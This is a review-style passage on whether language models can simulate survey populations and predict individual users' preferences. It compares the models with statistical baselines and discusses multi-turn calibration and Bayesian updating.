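*Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer. On six questions from Pew surveys, Jev's predicted shares were off by between 1.9 and 23.5 percentage points. One of its best predictions was that 61% of people would see men and women as similar in workplace abilities; the real share was 63%. But among women who described their values as traditional, it predicted 20% when the real share was 62%.

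### Why matching each question is not enough

Many uses of simulated surveys depend on how often particular answers occur together. Wu and Xiao give the example of a study of financial vulnerability that needs to know how many people have both credit-card debt and a car loan. If 40% of people have card debt and 30% have a car loan, the share with both could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

Stated percentages for single questions do not solve this problem. A researcher can use them to randomly assign answers to simulated people, but if each answer is drawn independently, 12% of the simulated people will have both debts, regardless of the real overlap.

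Another approach is to generate a person's card-debt answer first and include it in the prompt when predicting the car-loan answer. If the model's probabilities describe one consistent population, asking in the opposite order should produce the same combinations of answers in the same proportions. Wu and Xiao tried both orders on two sets of three questions, and the proportions differed each time. If the two results are a total variation distance D apart, at least one is at least D/2 from the real population. This check can reveal an error without any human answers to the later questions, but it cannot show which order is more accurate.

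In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole sets of answers by finding, for each real person, the simulated person whose answers to 100 questions were most similar. They took the 95th percentile of the distances between these pairs and divided it by the same figure for real people compared with each other. A score of 1 means the simulated people resemble real people as closely as another real sample would, and higher scores are worse.

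| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey, US | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Independent draws from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, which ignore any connection between a person's answers. This was partly because the models got the share of people giving each answer wrong. Once Kumagae and Kaneko corrected these shares, every model beat the independent draws, so the models captured something about which answers go together. Without this correction, the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched independent draws on the election survey.

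The Gaussian copula is a statistical model that uses no language model. For each simulated person, it draws a set of correlated random numbers, one per question, and converts each number into an answer. The conversion reproduces the real share of people who gave each answer, and the correlations reproduce how answers to each pair of questions are related. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the copula to the same people they tested it against, which gave it an advantage, so its score is best read as what a model can achieve with access to the real answers.

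An earlier method of scoring correlations did not detect the problem because it compares the average answers of demographic groups, so shuffling answers between people in the same group does not change the score. On the World Values Survey, it gave the independent draws 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 for one half of the real respondents compared with the other.

### Answers that fit together too well

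Simulated people's opinions are often more consistent across issues than real people's. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the demographics, party and ideology of people in three American surveys. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's answers. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol differed most from real people, although it answered all of a person's questions in one reply, which may have encouraged consistency.

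Making the answers more random weakens these correlations, but it also makes each simulated person unreliable. Bang and colleagues compared simulated answers with those of people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The open model Qwen3.8-27B gave answers that were only 33% to 59% as stable as those people's, under remedies such as a higher sampling temperature or a longer backstory. Real people differ from their party's line in ways that mostly persist, and random noise does not reproduce this.

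Improving one kind of accuracy can leave another unchanged or make it worse. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured three kinds separately, using a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated how accurate they found 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. Each person's discernment score was their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The researchers set aside 74 people as a pilot sample and predicted everyone else's answers with a small open model, Qwen3-8B.

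The test of structural fidelity checked whether 12 characteristics, such as age and open-mindedness, had the same relationship with discernment in the simulated data as in the real data. For marginal fidelity, the measure was the earth mover's distance between the real and simulated distributions of discernment scores. For individual fidelity, it was the correlation between people's real and predicted scores.

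| Method | Structural (higher is better) | Marginal (lower is better) | Individual (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only, all claims together | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Profile only, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Five example respondents, all claims together | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Five example respondents, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned on the pilot, with a separate classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

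When the model rated all the claims together, adding five example respondents cut the error in the predicted spread of opinion by two thirds, but did not improve the model's predictions of how opinions relate to people's characteristics. Among the prompting methods, asking about one claim at a time without examples best predicted these relationships and individuals' opinions, but predicted the spread worse than either method with examples. Fine-tuning did best on all three measures, though this result comes from one survey and one random pilot sample.

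### Competing with a statistical model

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 models with a Gaussian copula on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. Each model received profiles of 100 of the employees, with details such as age, education and role, and answered 68 questions about their work. The overall score combines the spread of answers, the correlations between them, the consistency of a questionnaire scale, an indirect effect of attitudes on performance, and differences between demographic groups.

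The best language model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. A copula fitted only to the other 163 employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. Newer models from the largest companies were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.79, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.61.

The tie between the best model and the copula depends on how the score weights its parts. With more weight on the indirect effect and the group differences, the language model led 0.80 to 0.70. The follow-up *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that samples of 100 are too small to distinguish the best language models from real respondents at the top of this scale. The part of the score that measures the spread of answers to each question did distinguish them. A second sample of real people scored 0.99 on it, the copula 0.98 and the best language model 0.90.

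The language models did worse on a separate test, in which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a simple classifier to tell simulated respondents from real ones. Given one of each, the classifier would rate a typical model's respondent as more likely to be simulated 99% of the time. It could not distinguish the copula's respondents from real ones, although for this test the researchers had fitted the copula to all 263 employees.

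The copula learned from real answers to the same 68 questions, while the language models had only the profiles. A researcher who already has such answers may gain little from a language model, but a copula cannot predict answers to a question that nobody has been asked.

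## How well do models predict what one person prefers?

Knowing more about a person usually improves a model's predictions of their answers, but often only slightly. The gains are largest when the model has the person's past judgements on similar questions. Long records of personality and background have helped much less, even when they contain hundreds of answers.

### Value profiles

Sorensen and colleagues compared three kinds of information about a rater: demographic facts, past ratings and value profiles. A language model called the encoder reads some of a rater's past ratings and writes a profile listing values or beliefs that could explain them. If a rater has judged several rude conversations harmless, the profile might mention a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new item and gives a probability for each possible rating. It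 doesn't see the past ratings, so its only information about the rater is the profile.

The researchers gave the encoder instructions but no extra training. They trained the decoder, a small version of Google's Gemma 2, on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, repeating this with five random splits. For each rater, they used a random selection of ratings to write the profile and kept the rest for the decoder to predict.

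They also trained a decoder that received only the item. The usable information in a description of a rater is the fall in log loss compared with that uninformed decoder:

usable information = average of −ln P(y | x) − average of −ln P(y | x, d)

Here y is the rating the person gave, x is the item and d is the description. Suppose the uninformed decoder gives Maria a 0.62 chance of preferring the expansion reply, and the informed one gives her 0.80. If she does prefer it, their losses are 0.48 and 0.22, so her choice adds 0.26 to the sum that is averaged. If she prefers the other reply, her choice subtracts 0.64. A description that makes the decoder overconfident can therefore score below zero. This happened on DICES, where the decoder predicted worse with profiles written by two smaller encoders than with no information.

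Five of the six datasets appeared in earlier sections. The sixth contains 37,000 hate speech judgements by 864 people. The table shows accuracy for new raters, with usable information in brackets. The best encoder, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the profiles. In the last column, the decoder receives up to 32 past ratings directly (16 for DICES and 8 for the last two datasets).

| Dataset | No information | Demographics | Value profile | Past ratings |
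|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 52.0% | 61.0% (0.128) | 60.3% (0.117) | 62.3% (0.158) |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% (0.003) | 74.8% (0.060) | 76.3% (0.079) |
| DICES | 71.8% | 71.6% (0.002) | 75.7% (0.074) | 77.0% (0.105) |
| ValuePrism | 59.2% | None recorded | 77.3% (0.286) | 77.9% (0.305) |
| Habermas data | 24.8% | 25.3% (0.016) | 25.8% (0.022) | 27.9% (0.042) |
| PRISM | 56.6% | 58.6% (0.005) | 60.4% (0.020) | 58.0% (0.009) |

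On the four larger datasets, past ratings were the most informative, followed by value profiles and then demographics. The exception was OpinionQA, where demographics were more informative than profiles, mostly because of political variables. Usable information was 0.091 for ideology alone and 0.069 for party, but 0.002 or less for each of sex, region, income and education. A person's stated ideology is close to being an opinion itself, so it should predict answers to a political survey.

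Profiles kept 71% to 76% of the usable information in past ratings on the three larger datasets with human raters, and 94% on ValuePrism. Sorensen and colleagues used values, rights and duties as the "raters" in ValuePrism instead of people, so the 94% shows that an encoder can work out a principle such as honesty from judgements that follow it.

The information that profiles preserve improves predictions only modestly. On OpinionQA, giving the decoder 32 of a person's past ratings raised the geometric mean of the probability it assigned to their actual answers from 0.37 to 0.44 (calculated from the log losses).

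The gains from profiles were smallest on PRISM, the only one of the six datasets in which people compared chatbot replies. The decoder with profiles had a log loss of 0.665, compared with 0.684 for the uninformed decoder and 0.693 for an even guess between two replies. The test was hard because the decoder had to tell a person's favourite reply from the next-highest rated one, and most profiles were based on only a few choices. The results are also noisy because there were only about 8,000 ratings in total. Sorensen and colleagues used only the first turn of each conversation, so they did not test whether a profile predicts what someone prefers later on.

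Much of the information in the profiles is about a rater's general type. The researchers also sorted raters into groups, each with one shared profile, and gave the decoder the group's profile instead of the rater's own. With eight groups, the group profiles kept 93% of the usable information on DICES and 77% on OpinionQA, compared with 71% and 74% for individual profiles. Two groups kept 60% on DICES, mainly by separating people who tolerate offensive language from people who are sensitive to it. Grouping worked less well for hate speech judgements, where eight groups kept only 46%.

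### Calibrated, but weak at predicting disagreement

The decoders' probabilities were well calibrated, with points close to the diagonal on reliability diagrams. The decoders' training seems to matter for calibration. Without that training, an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 was more accurate than the base model on five of the six datasets, but the base model had a lower log loss on four because it was better calibrated.

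Decoders that received other descriptions of the rater were similarly calibrated, so good calibration is not evidence that the profiles helped. The diagrams also pool many raters, so they cannot show whether the probabilities are right for any particular person.

Sorensen and colleagues then tested whether predictions for individuals can be combined to estimate how often people in a group agree. For each item, they used 100 profiles written without that item to calculate how often two raters would agree. They compared this with how often real raters agreed, on the three datasets where the test was possible. The predictions explained less than 20% of the variation in real agreement across items (R² below 0.2).

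Some of that weakness comes from the human data. Items typically had only about five raters. With five raters and two possible answers, the observed rate of agreement can only be 100% (a 5–0 split), 60% (4–1) or 40% (3–2), so even a perfect prediction of the underlying rate would often differ from the observed rate. Still, the result is too weak to justify using these simulated raters to find the items that divide people.

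### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular real person, based on detailed records of them. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset for building such twins. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions each, which took each person almost two and a half hours over four sessions. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and classic experiments on biases in judgement. The last session repeated 88 questions to measure how consistently people answered.

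They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, each person's other answers and asked it to predict the answers to those 88 questions. On a yes/no question, a prediction scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. On a numerical scale, it scored 1 minus the error as a fraction of the scale's range, so a guess of 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.83.

The digital twins' accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people's own repeated answers and 59.2% for random guessing. Toubia and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and report a ratio of 87.7%. Measured from the accuracy of random guessing, the twins' gain was only a little over half that of people's repeated answers. On some questions, the twins' answers barely differed from one another. In one choice between two lotteries, all the twins chose the safer option, while real people were split.

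Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, with 164 outcomes. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's full record, only the 14 demographic facts, or no information about the person. They calculated accuracy as before and, for each outcome, the correlation across people between real and predicted answers.

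| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation is above zero even without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's predictions varied with the version. The full record improved the correlation compared with demographics, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Changing the model made little difference. The highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not exceed it.

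### How high accuracy and low correlation fit together

The encouraging accuracy in the first study and the low correlation in the follow-up are compatible because accuracy and correlation measure different things. Accuracy was slightly higher in the follow-up, at 74.8%, so harder questions alone don't explain the twins' low correlation.

Accuracy depends on how close a prediction is to a person's answer, so a model can score well by predicting something near the average answer for everyone. Correlation across people is not affected by the average and depends only on whether the model predicts higher answers for people who give higher answers.

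Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people of similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. Given their full records, it might predict 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are off by one point per person, so their accuracy is the same, but only the second set puts the two people in the right order.

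Something similar happened with one of the real outcomes, also about lacking control. The full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. A twin that orders people correctly could be useful for deciding whom to contact about a product, even if its predicted ratings are wrong. At a correlation of 0.2, though, the predictions account for only about 4% of the differences between people.

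The twins' answers were also too close to the model's default answers, and they varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. When Peng and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the people they represented, but by only 0.175 from the answers the model gave with no personal information and 0.132 from those it gave with demographics alone.

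### Competing with the average answer

If predictions near the average score well, the average itself is an obvious baseline. Ahn and colleagues compared published language model predictions on four datasets with this item-mean baseline, which predicts the average answer for everyone. They also used the squared correlation described earlier to calculate how much of the variation in people's differences from the average the model explained.

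| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | Individual differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up to Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline scored higher on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. (SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments, and the table shows scores for 40 that the researchers kept out of the model's training.) On Twin-2K-500, the baseline reached 92.6% of people's own consistency without any information about the person it was predicting. The twins' 87.7% is therefore not evidence that they captured individual differences.

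The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, which uses other people's answers to the same question. The models don't have those answers, and neither would a company asking about a new product. A model can also lose to the baseline because it misestimates the average, even if its predictions reflect something about the person. The last column is therefore more informative about individuals than the accuracy scores. It shows that the predictions contain a little information specific to each person, since the share explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing when Ahn and colleagues replaced each person's predictions in the follow-up studies with those made for someone else.

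People's inconsistency accounts for less than half of the gap. Using the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61.2% of the variation in people's differences from the average was stable over about four weeks. No model could be expected to predict the rest. The digital twins explained 5.3% of the variation, about a twelfth of the stable part.

Only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points of stable variation come from some people giving higher answers in general. The other 54.8 come from a person's reactions to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of that part.

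### When personal information helps

Either the records lack the relevant information or the models fail to use it, and there is some evidence for the second explanation. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method for data with many variables, to the same records. It explained 15.4% of individual differences on Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% in the follow-up, two to three times as much as the language models did. The regression had an advantage because it learned from other participants' answers how the records related to each question, while a language model has to infer this. Still, the result means the records contain usable information that the models missed.

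Accuracy also depends on how relevant a person's records are to the question. On ten questions about participants' support for government policies, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of the question-specific variation, compared with 0.4 points on 29 other questions. The records included party and ideology, which probably helped. But a political subject doesn't guarantee better predictions, since Peng and colleagues found lower correlations than average on political outcomes in the follow-up studies.

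Personal information helped more clearly in the work on value profiles. On OpinionQA, the uninformed decoder had learned from thousands of other people's answers to the same 77 questions, so it resembles an item-mean baseline. Adding a person's past answers raised accuracy from 52.0% to 62.3%. Those answers came from the same survey as the questions to be predicted, whereas a twin might have to predict someone's view of a hiring algorithm from a personality test. Like the ridge regression, the decoder was also trained on how people's answers relate to each other.

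However, training does not always help with new questions. One version of the SocSci210 model explained 7.6% of individual differences in the experiments used to train it but only 0.7% in the others. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers raised the typical spread of its predictions for the follow-up studies from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the model became worse at matching answers to the right people, as the question-specific variation it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

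### Which chatbot does a person prefer?

There is less evidence about preferences between chatbot replies than about survey answers. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models. They ranked up to 20 models for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared each ranking with the one based on everyone's votes.

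Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models in two ways. Elo ratings start every model at the same score and adjust the scores after each vote, while the Bradley–Terry method fits all the votes at once. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. With Bradley–Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that overall rankings do not represent most users' preferences.

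The small number of votes per user could explain much of this. Users averaged 59 queries each. Each vote compares two models, so 59 votes spread over 20 models give about six comparisons per model, and 25 votes give two or three.

A correlation of 0.43 could appear even if all users had identical tastes. Suppose they did, and that the models' true chances of winning a comparison ranged evenly from 30% to 70%. After six comparisons, a model's measured win rate would typically be off by about 20 percentage points, while the models' true win rates would typically be only about 12 points from their average. One user's measured win rates would then correlate with the true ones at about 0.5, or 0.35 for a user with 25 votes. The 30% to 70% range is invented, and a wider one would give higher correlations.

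This noise does not fully explain a correlation of 0.04. Differences in taste do not explain it well either, because Elo scores from the same votes showed ten times as much agreement. Bradley–Terry scores are unstable when votes are scarce. If a model wins its only comparison, no finite score fits that result best, so the model can end up at the top of the user's ranking. Under Elo, a first win against an equally rated opponent raises a model's score only from 1,000 to 1,016.

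Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Bradley–Terry detects personal preferences that Elo smooths towards the aggregate. This is doubtful because a user's Elo scores depend only on that user's votes. Any smoothing would pull the models' scores closer together, not towards other people's ranking.

A better test would split each user's votes in half and check whether the two halves produce similar rankings. Another would create artificial users by drawing 59 votes at random from different people. If the artificial users' rankings differed from the overall ranking as much as real users' rankings do, the real users' differences would not be evidence of personal taste. Gârbacea and colleagues report confidence intervals for the average correlation across users, which do not measure how reliable each user's ranking is.

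The researchers also predicted each user's model scores from the topics and writing style of their queries. This reduced the average error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average scores for every user. They trained the predictors on 97 users and tested them on 18, but chose the predictors' designs by their performance on those same 18, so the improvement for new users is probably smaller.

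### Judging replies against a person's stated needs

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models prefer the reply that suits a particular user. Its 2,830 questions come from an existing dataset that also records what each user wanted from an answer. For example, someone asking about a problem at work might want advice on talking to a supervisor. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that covered what the user wanted and another that deliberately avoided it. A reward model was correct if it preferred the first reply.

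Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 75.94% on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It scored 75.51% on society and culture and 72.36% on arts and entertainment. The models received no information about the user in these tests, so the scores show how often a generally good reply is also the one that suits the user. They are little evidence of how well a model can use information about a user.

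Some of the above-chance accuracy may also come from differences in the quality of the replies. Human checkers rated the suitable replies 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, depending on the subject, and the others 4.30 to 4.55. A reward model could use that gap to pick the suitable reply without any information about the user, although Ma and colleagues regard both kinds of reply as high quality.

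When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the list of what the user wanted, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. Applying known requirements is therefore easy, at least for the model that wrote the replies, but inferring them from a user's history is harder. Adding ten of the user's earlier posts to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn those posts into a list of likely requirements restored most of the lost accuracy and often gave higher accuracy than using no history.

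Reward models trained with personal information had mixed results. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the user's profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 7.4 percentage points. With a 3-billion-parameter version, which was often more accurate to begin with, several methods did worse with the profile.

A model with a perfect score might still fail to predict people's choices, because the users never saw the two replies and the correct answer depends on their recorded requirements. Someone who asked for advice about a supervisor might still prefer a reply without that advice because the reply is shorter or kinder. The benchmark also has only one question per user, so it cannot show whether a model is consistently right about the same person.

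## Do predictions about a user improve as a conversation goes on?

Every choice a user makes in a conversation is evidence about their later choices. A model that uses this evidence well should become more certain on average, with probabilities that stay calibrated at every turn.

Suppose half of all users like short replies and choose the shorter of two replies 80% of the time. The other half like detail and choose the shorter reply only 30% of the time. Before a new user has chosen anything, the chance of a short choice is 55%, the average of the two. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would make the observed choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After one short choice, the probability that the user likes short replies is

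(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

A second short choice raises it to 0.88, so the chance that the third choice is also short is 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.74.

| Choices so far | Share of users | Probability of liking short replies | Probability that the next choice is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Short | 55% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Long | 45% | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Short, short | 36.5% | 0.88 | 0.74 |
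| One of each | 37% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Long, long | 26.5% | 0.08 | 0.34 |

The expected Brier score falls from 0.248 before a user has made any choices to 0.232 after one choice and 0.222 after two. It cannot fall below 0.185, because even a user whose type is known for certain sometimes chooses the less likely reply. But a user who picks one short and one long reply is slightly harder to predict than one who hasn't made any choices.

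The predictions in the table have two properties that any Bayesian predictor's must have if users' tastes are stable. The order of the user's choices doesn't affect the prediction, and the current prediction equals the average of the possible next ones, weighted by their probabilities (0.55 × 0.66 + 0.45 × 0.41 = 0.55). The second is called the martingale property. If a model's predictions rise on average, whatever the user chooses, the model is becoming more confident without evidence.

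A model's uncertainty can fall during a conversation without its predictions becoming more accurate. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) describes a film recommender that asks questions to reduce the entropy of its recommendations, which it measures by generating the list repeatedly. Low entropy means the lists are consistent, but they could consistently contain films the user dislikes.

### Calibration at each round

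Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, require that for every turn t and every level of confidence c,

P(the answer at turn t is correct | confidence at turn t = c) = c.

When a model predicts preferences, the correct answer is the reply the user chooses. An evaluator can test how well calibrated the model is at each turn by calculating a separate expected calibration error (ECE) for that turn.

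Measuring calibration across all turns together can hide poor calibration on a single turn. Zhang, Li and their co-authors asked a small Llama model trivia questions, then sent messages that tried to persuade it to change its answers. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.4% on the first turn and 26.4% on the second, where it was badly overconfident, but 9.4% when they pooled the turns. The questions were factual, so the experiment doesn't measure how well models predict preferences.

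A model that always predicts 55% in the example passes this test at every turn without learning anything. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) defines a stricter condition, conversation calibration. Each day, two parties with different information take turns predicting the outcome of a new case. Over the many days on which the conversation reaches a given round, a party's predictions in that round must be calibrated. They must also be calibrated within each group when those days are grouped by the other party's previous prediction, with similar predictions placed together.

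The idea applies to the example if we replace the other party's prediction with the user's last choice. The constant 55% prediction then fails, because 66% of users who have just chosen a short reply choose a short one again. A model that uses only the last choice still passes. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose a condition that can rule out such a model, which they call "conversation swap regret". They take all the cases in which a party made a particular prediction after receiving a particular prediction from the other party, and require that no predictor from a chosen class would have had a lower squared error on those cases. If the class includes a predictor that uses both of the user's choices, the model that uses only the last one fails.

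### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) tests models on recommending flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, then learns which one the user wanted. The user's choices come from a formula that gives each of the four features a fixed weight and always picks the flight with the highest total, so an ideal Bayesian assistant can calculate exactly how much each choice reveals. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

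*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Google's Gemma 2 on this task. The original version matched the ideal assistant's recommendation about one time in three, roughly the rate expected from random guessing. A version that Qiu and colleagues had trained on the users' true choices matched it 69% of the time, and one they had trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations matched it 84% of the time. Those recommendations include reasonable mistakes from early rounds, when nobody could yet know what the user wanted.

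Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either trained model's accuracy, as Bayes' rule requires. By contrast, *Everything Is Prediction*, a review, reports that ordinary language models only partly pass tests of the martingale property and that the order of examples in a prompt affects their predictions.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained simple probes to read estimates of the user's preferences from the models' internal activity. The model trained on true choices did not use all the information in those estimates when making recommendations. The other model's recommendations were about as good as its estimates allowed, and its uncertainty correlated more strongly with the ideal assistant's (0.61 compared with 0.30).

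Both trained models put more probability on their chosen flight than the ideal assistant did. The models may be overconfident, but this comparison can't establish that. The assistant's probabilities come from a formula that converts differences in expected value into probabilities, so they aren't the chances that the user will pick each flight. If the assistant knew the user's weights exactly and one flight had an expected value 0.5 higher than each of the other two, the formula at its basic setting would give that flight only 45%, although this user would choose it every time. Testing calibration would require comparing the models' probabilities with the users' choices.

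### Why turns are harder to score than survey items

One user's turns are not independent. If a model misjudges someone's taste on the first turn, it will probably misjudge it on the fifth. For users with m turns each, the number of judgements shrinks to an effective number of roughly

(total judgements) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the model's errors on two turns by the same user. With 100 users, ten turns each and a correlation of 0.3, a thousand judgements are worth about 270. The margin of error on an accuracy of 70% is then 5.5 percentage points instead of 2.8. Evaluators can account for this by resampling whole users instead of single turns, or with a statistical model that gives each user and each conversation its own baseline. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the second method.

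Earlier choices also affect which replies a user sees later. In PRISM, for example, only the model that wins the first turn continues, so later replies are more alike. A predictor's accuracy could fall from turn to turn even as it learns about the user, because choices between similar replies are harder to predict. A fairer test compares predictions for the same turn made with and without the earlier conversation.

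Dissatisfied users may leave a conversation early, which changes the average among those who remain. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like 80% of its replies and the other half like 40%, so the average is 60%. If half of the second group leave after the first turn, the average among the remaining users rises to 67%, though nobody's taste has changed and the chatbot is no better. A model that still predicted 60% for everyone would look underconfident. Conversation calibration covers only the conversations that reach a given round, so it doesn't show what the missing users would have chosen.

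Finally, preferences can change, so the more often people change, the less old evidence should count. In the example with short and long replies, if users had a 10% chance of switching type before each new choice, the prediction after two short choices would be 69% instead of 74%.

Dey and colleagues tested whether chatbots detect such changes. They generated about 25,000 turns of conversation with 250 invented users in five languages. At each turn, one of the user's preferences was established, uncertain or revised. For example, a user might say they like savoury food, later mention exploring bakeries, and eventually say they now enjoy something sweet. Human raters chose the reply that directly applied the original preference 90% of the time when it was established, 9% when it was uncertain and 6% after it was revised.

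In a study by Dey and colleagues, eight models took a suitable approach in 83% of their replies when the user's preference was established, but only 37% when it was uncertain and 48% when the user had revised it. After a revision, most of the unsuitable replies followed the old preference. The models did much better when they chose from four written replies, two of which were suitable, and were correct 82% to 90% of the time. So they could often recognise a suitable reply that they did not produce themselves. Dey and colleagues call the share of replies that take an acceptable approach "strategy calibration", but this measure does not involve predicted probabilities.

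### Choosing whom to ask and what to ask

A survey can also proceed in rounds, where the answers from each round help determine the next question. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called adaptive group elicitation. It aims to predict how everyone in a group would answer a set of target questions while asking only some members other questions.

To choose a question, a language model estimates how much the answers would reduce its uncertainty about the target questions:

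expected gain = sum over people of (entropy now − average entropy after that person's answer).

The model calculates a question's expected gain by simulating the possible answers and averaging the gain from each. A question that everyone would answer the same way has no expected gain, because the answer would not distinguish one user from another.

The method chooses people using a graph neural network, which links respondents to their demographic traits and to the answers they have given. The network represents each person as a list of numbers, and people with similar lists tend to answer alike. The method sorts people into clusters, one for each interview it can conduct, and asks the person at the centre of each. The network then predicts everyone else's answer, and the next round begins.

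Ding and colleagues trained the system on respondents in the American South and tested it on respondents in the West. They used 30 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study (CES), a large American survey, and 30 from OpinionQA. The table shows accuracy on the target questions after four rounds.

| Share of people asked in each round | CES, people chosen at random | CES, people chosen by the method | OpinionQA, people chosen at random | OpinionQA, people chosen by the method |
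|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 76.0% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 30% | 78.4% | 79.0% | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| 50% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 49.0% | 49.6% |
| Everyone | 80.6% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |

Even asking everyone four questions raised the network's accuracy by only four or five points over asking no one. Choosing whom to ask mattered much more for people whose answers are hard to predict from other people's. Among the 5% of people in the CES whose own answers helped prediction most, accuracy was 42% when the researchers asked no one, 72% when they asked a random half of the sample and 83% when the method chose which half to ask.

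Ding and colleagues also score the probabilities, using the Brier score and perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss, so an even guess between two answers scores 2, and lower is better. They compared their method with three simpler ones when 10%, 30% or 50% of people answered in each round. On both surveys and at all three levels, their method had the lowest Brier score and perplexity after the first round, and its lead grew with further rounds. Two of the simpler methods, which did not fill in missing answers, improved modestly. The third asked a language model to fill in each person's missing answers separately, and its scores often got worse over the rounds. They worsened most when few people answered, and the effect was clearer in perplexity, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

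The example with two types of user shows how this can happen. After one short choice, the chance of another is 66%. Suppose the model fills in "short" as the most likely next answer instead of asking the user, then treats this guess as a real choice. Its next prediction rises to 74%, and after a second invented answer to 77%. The correct figure is still 66%, because the model has no new information about the user. Averaging over both possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, would have kept the prediction at 66%.

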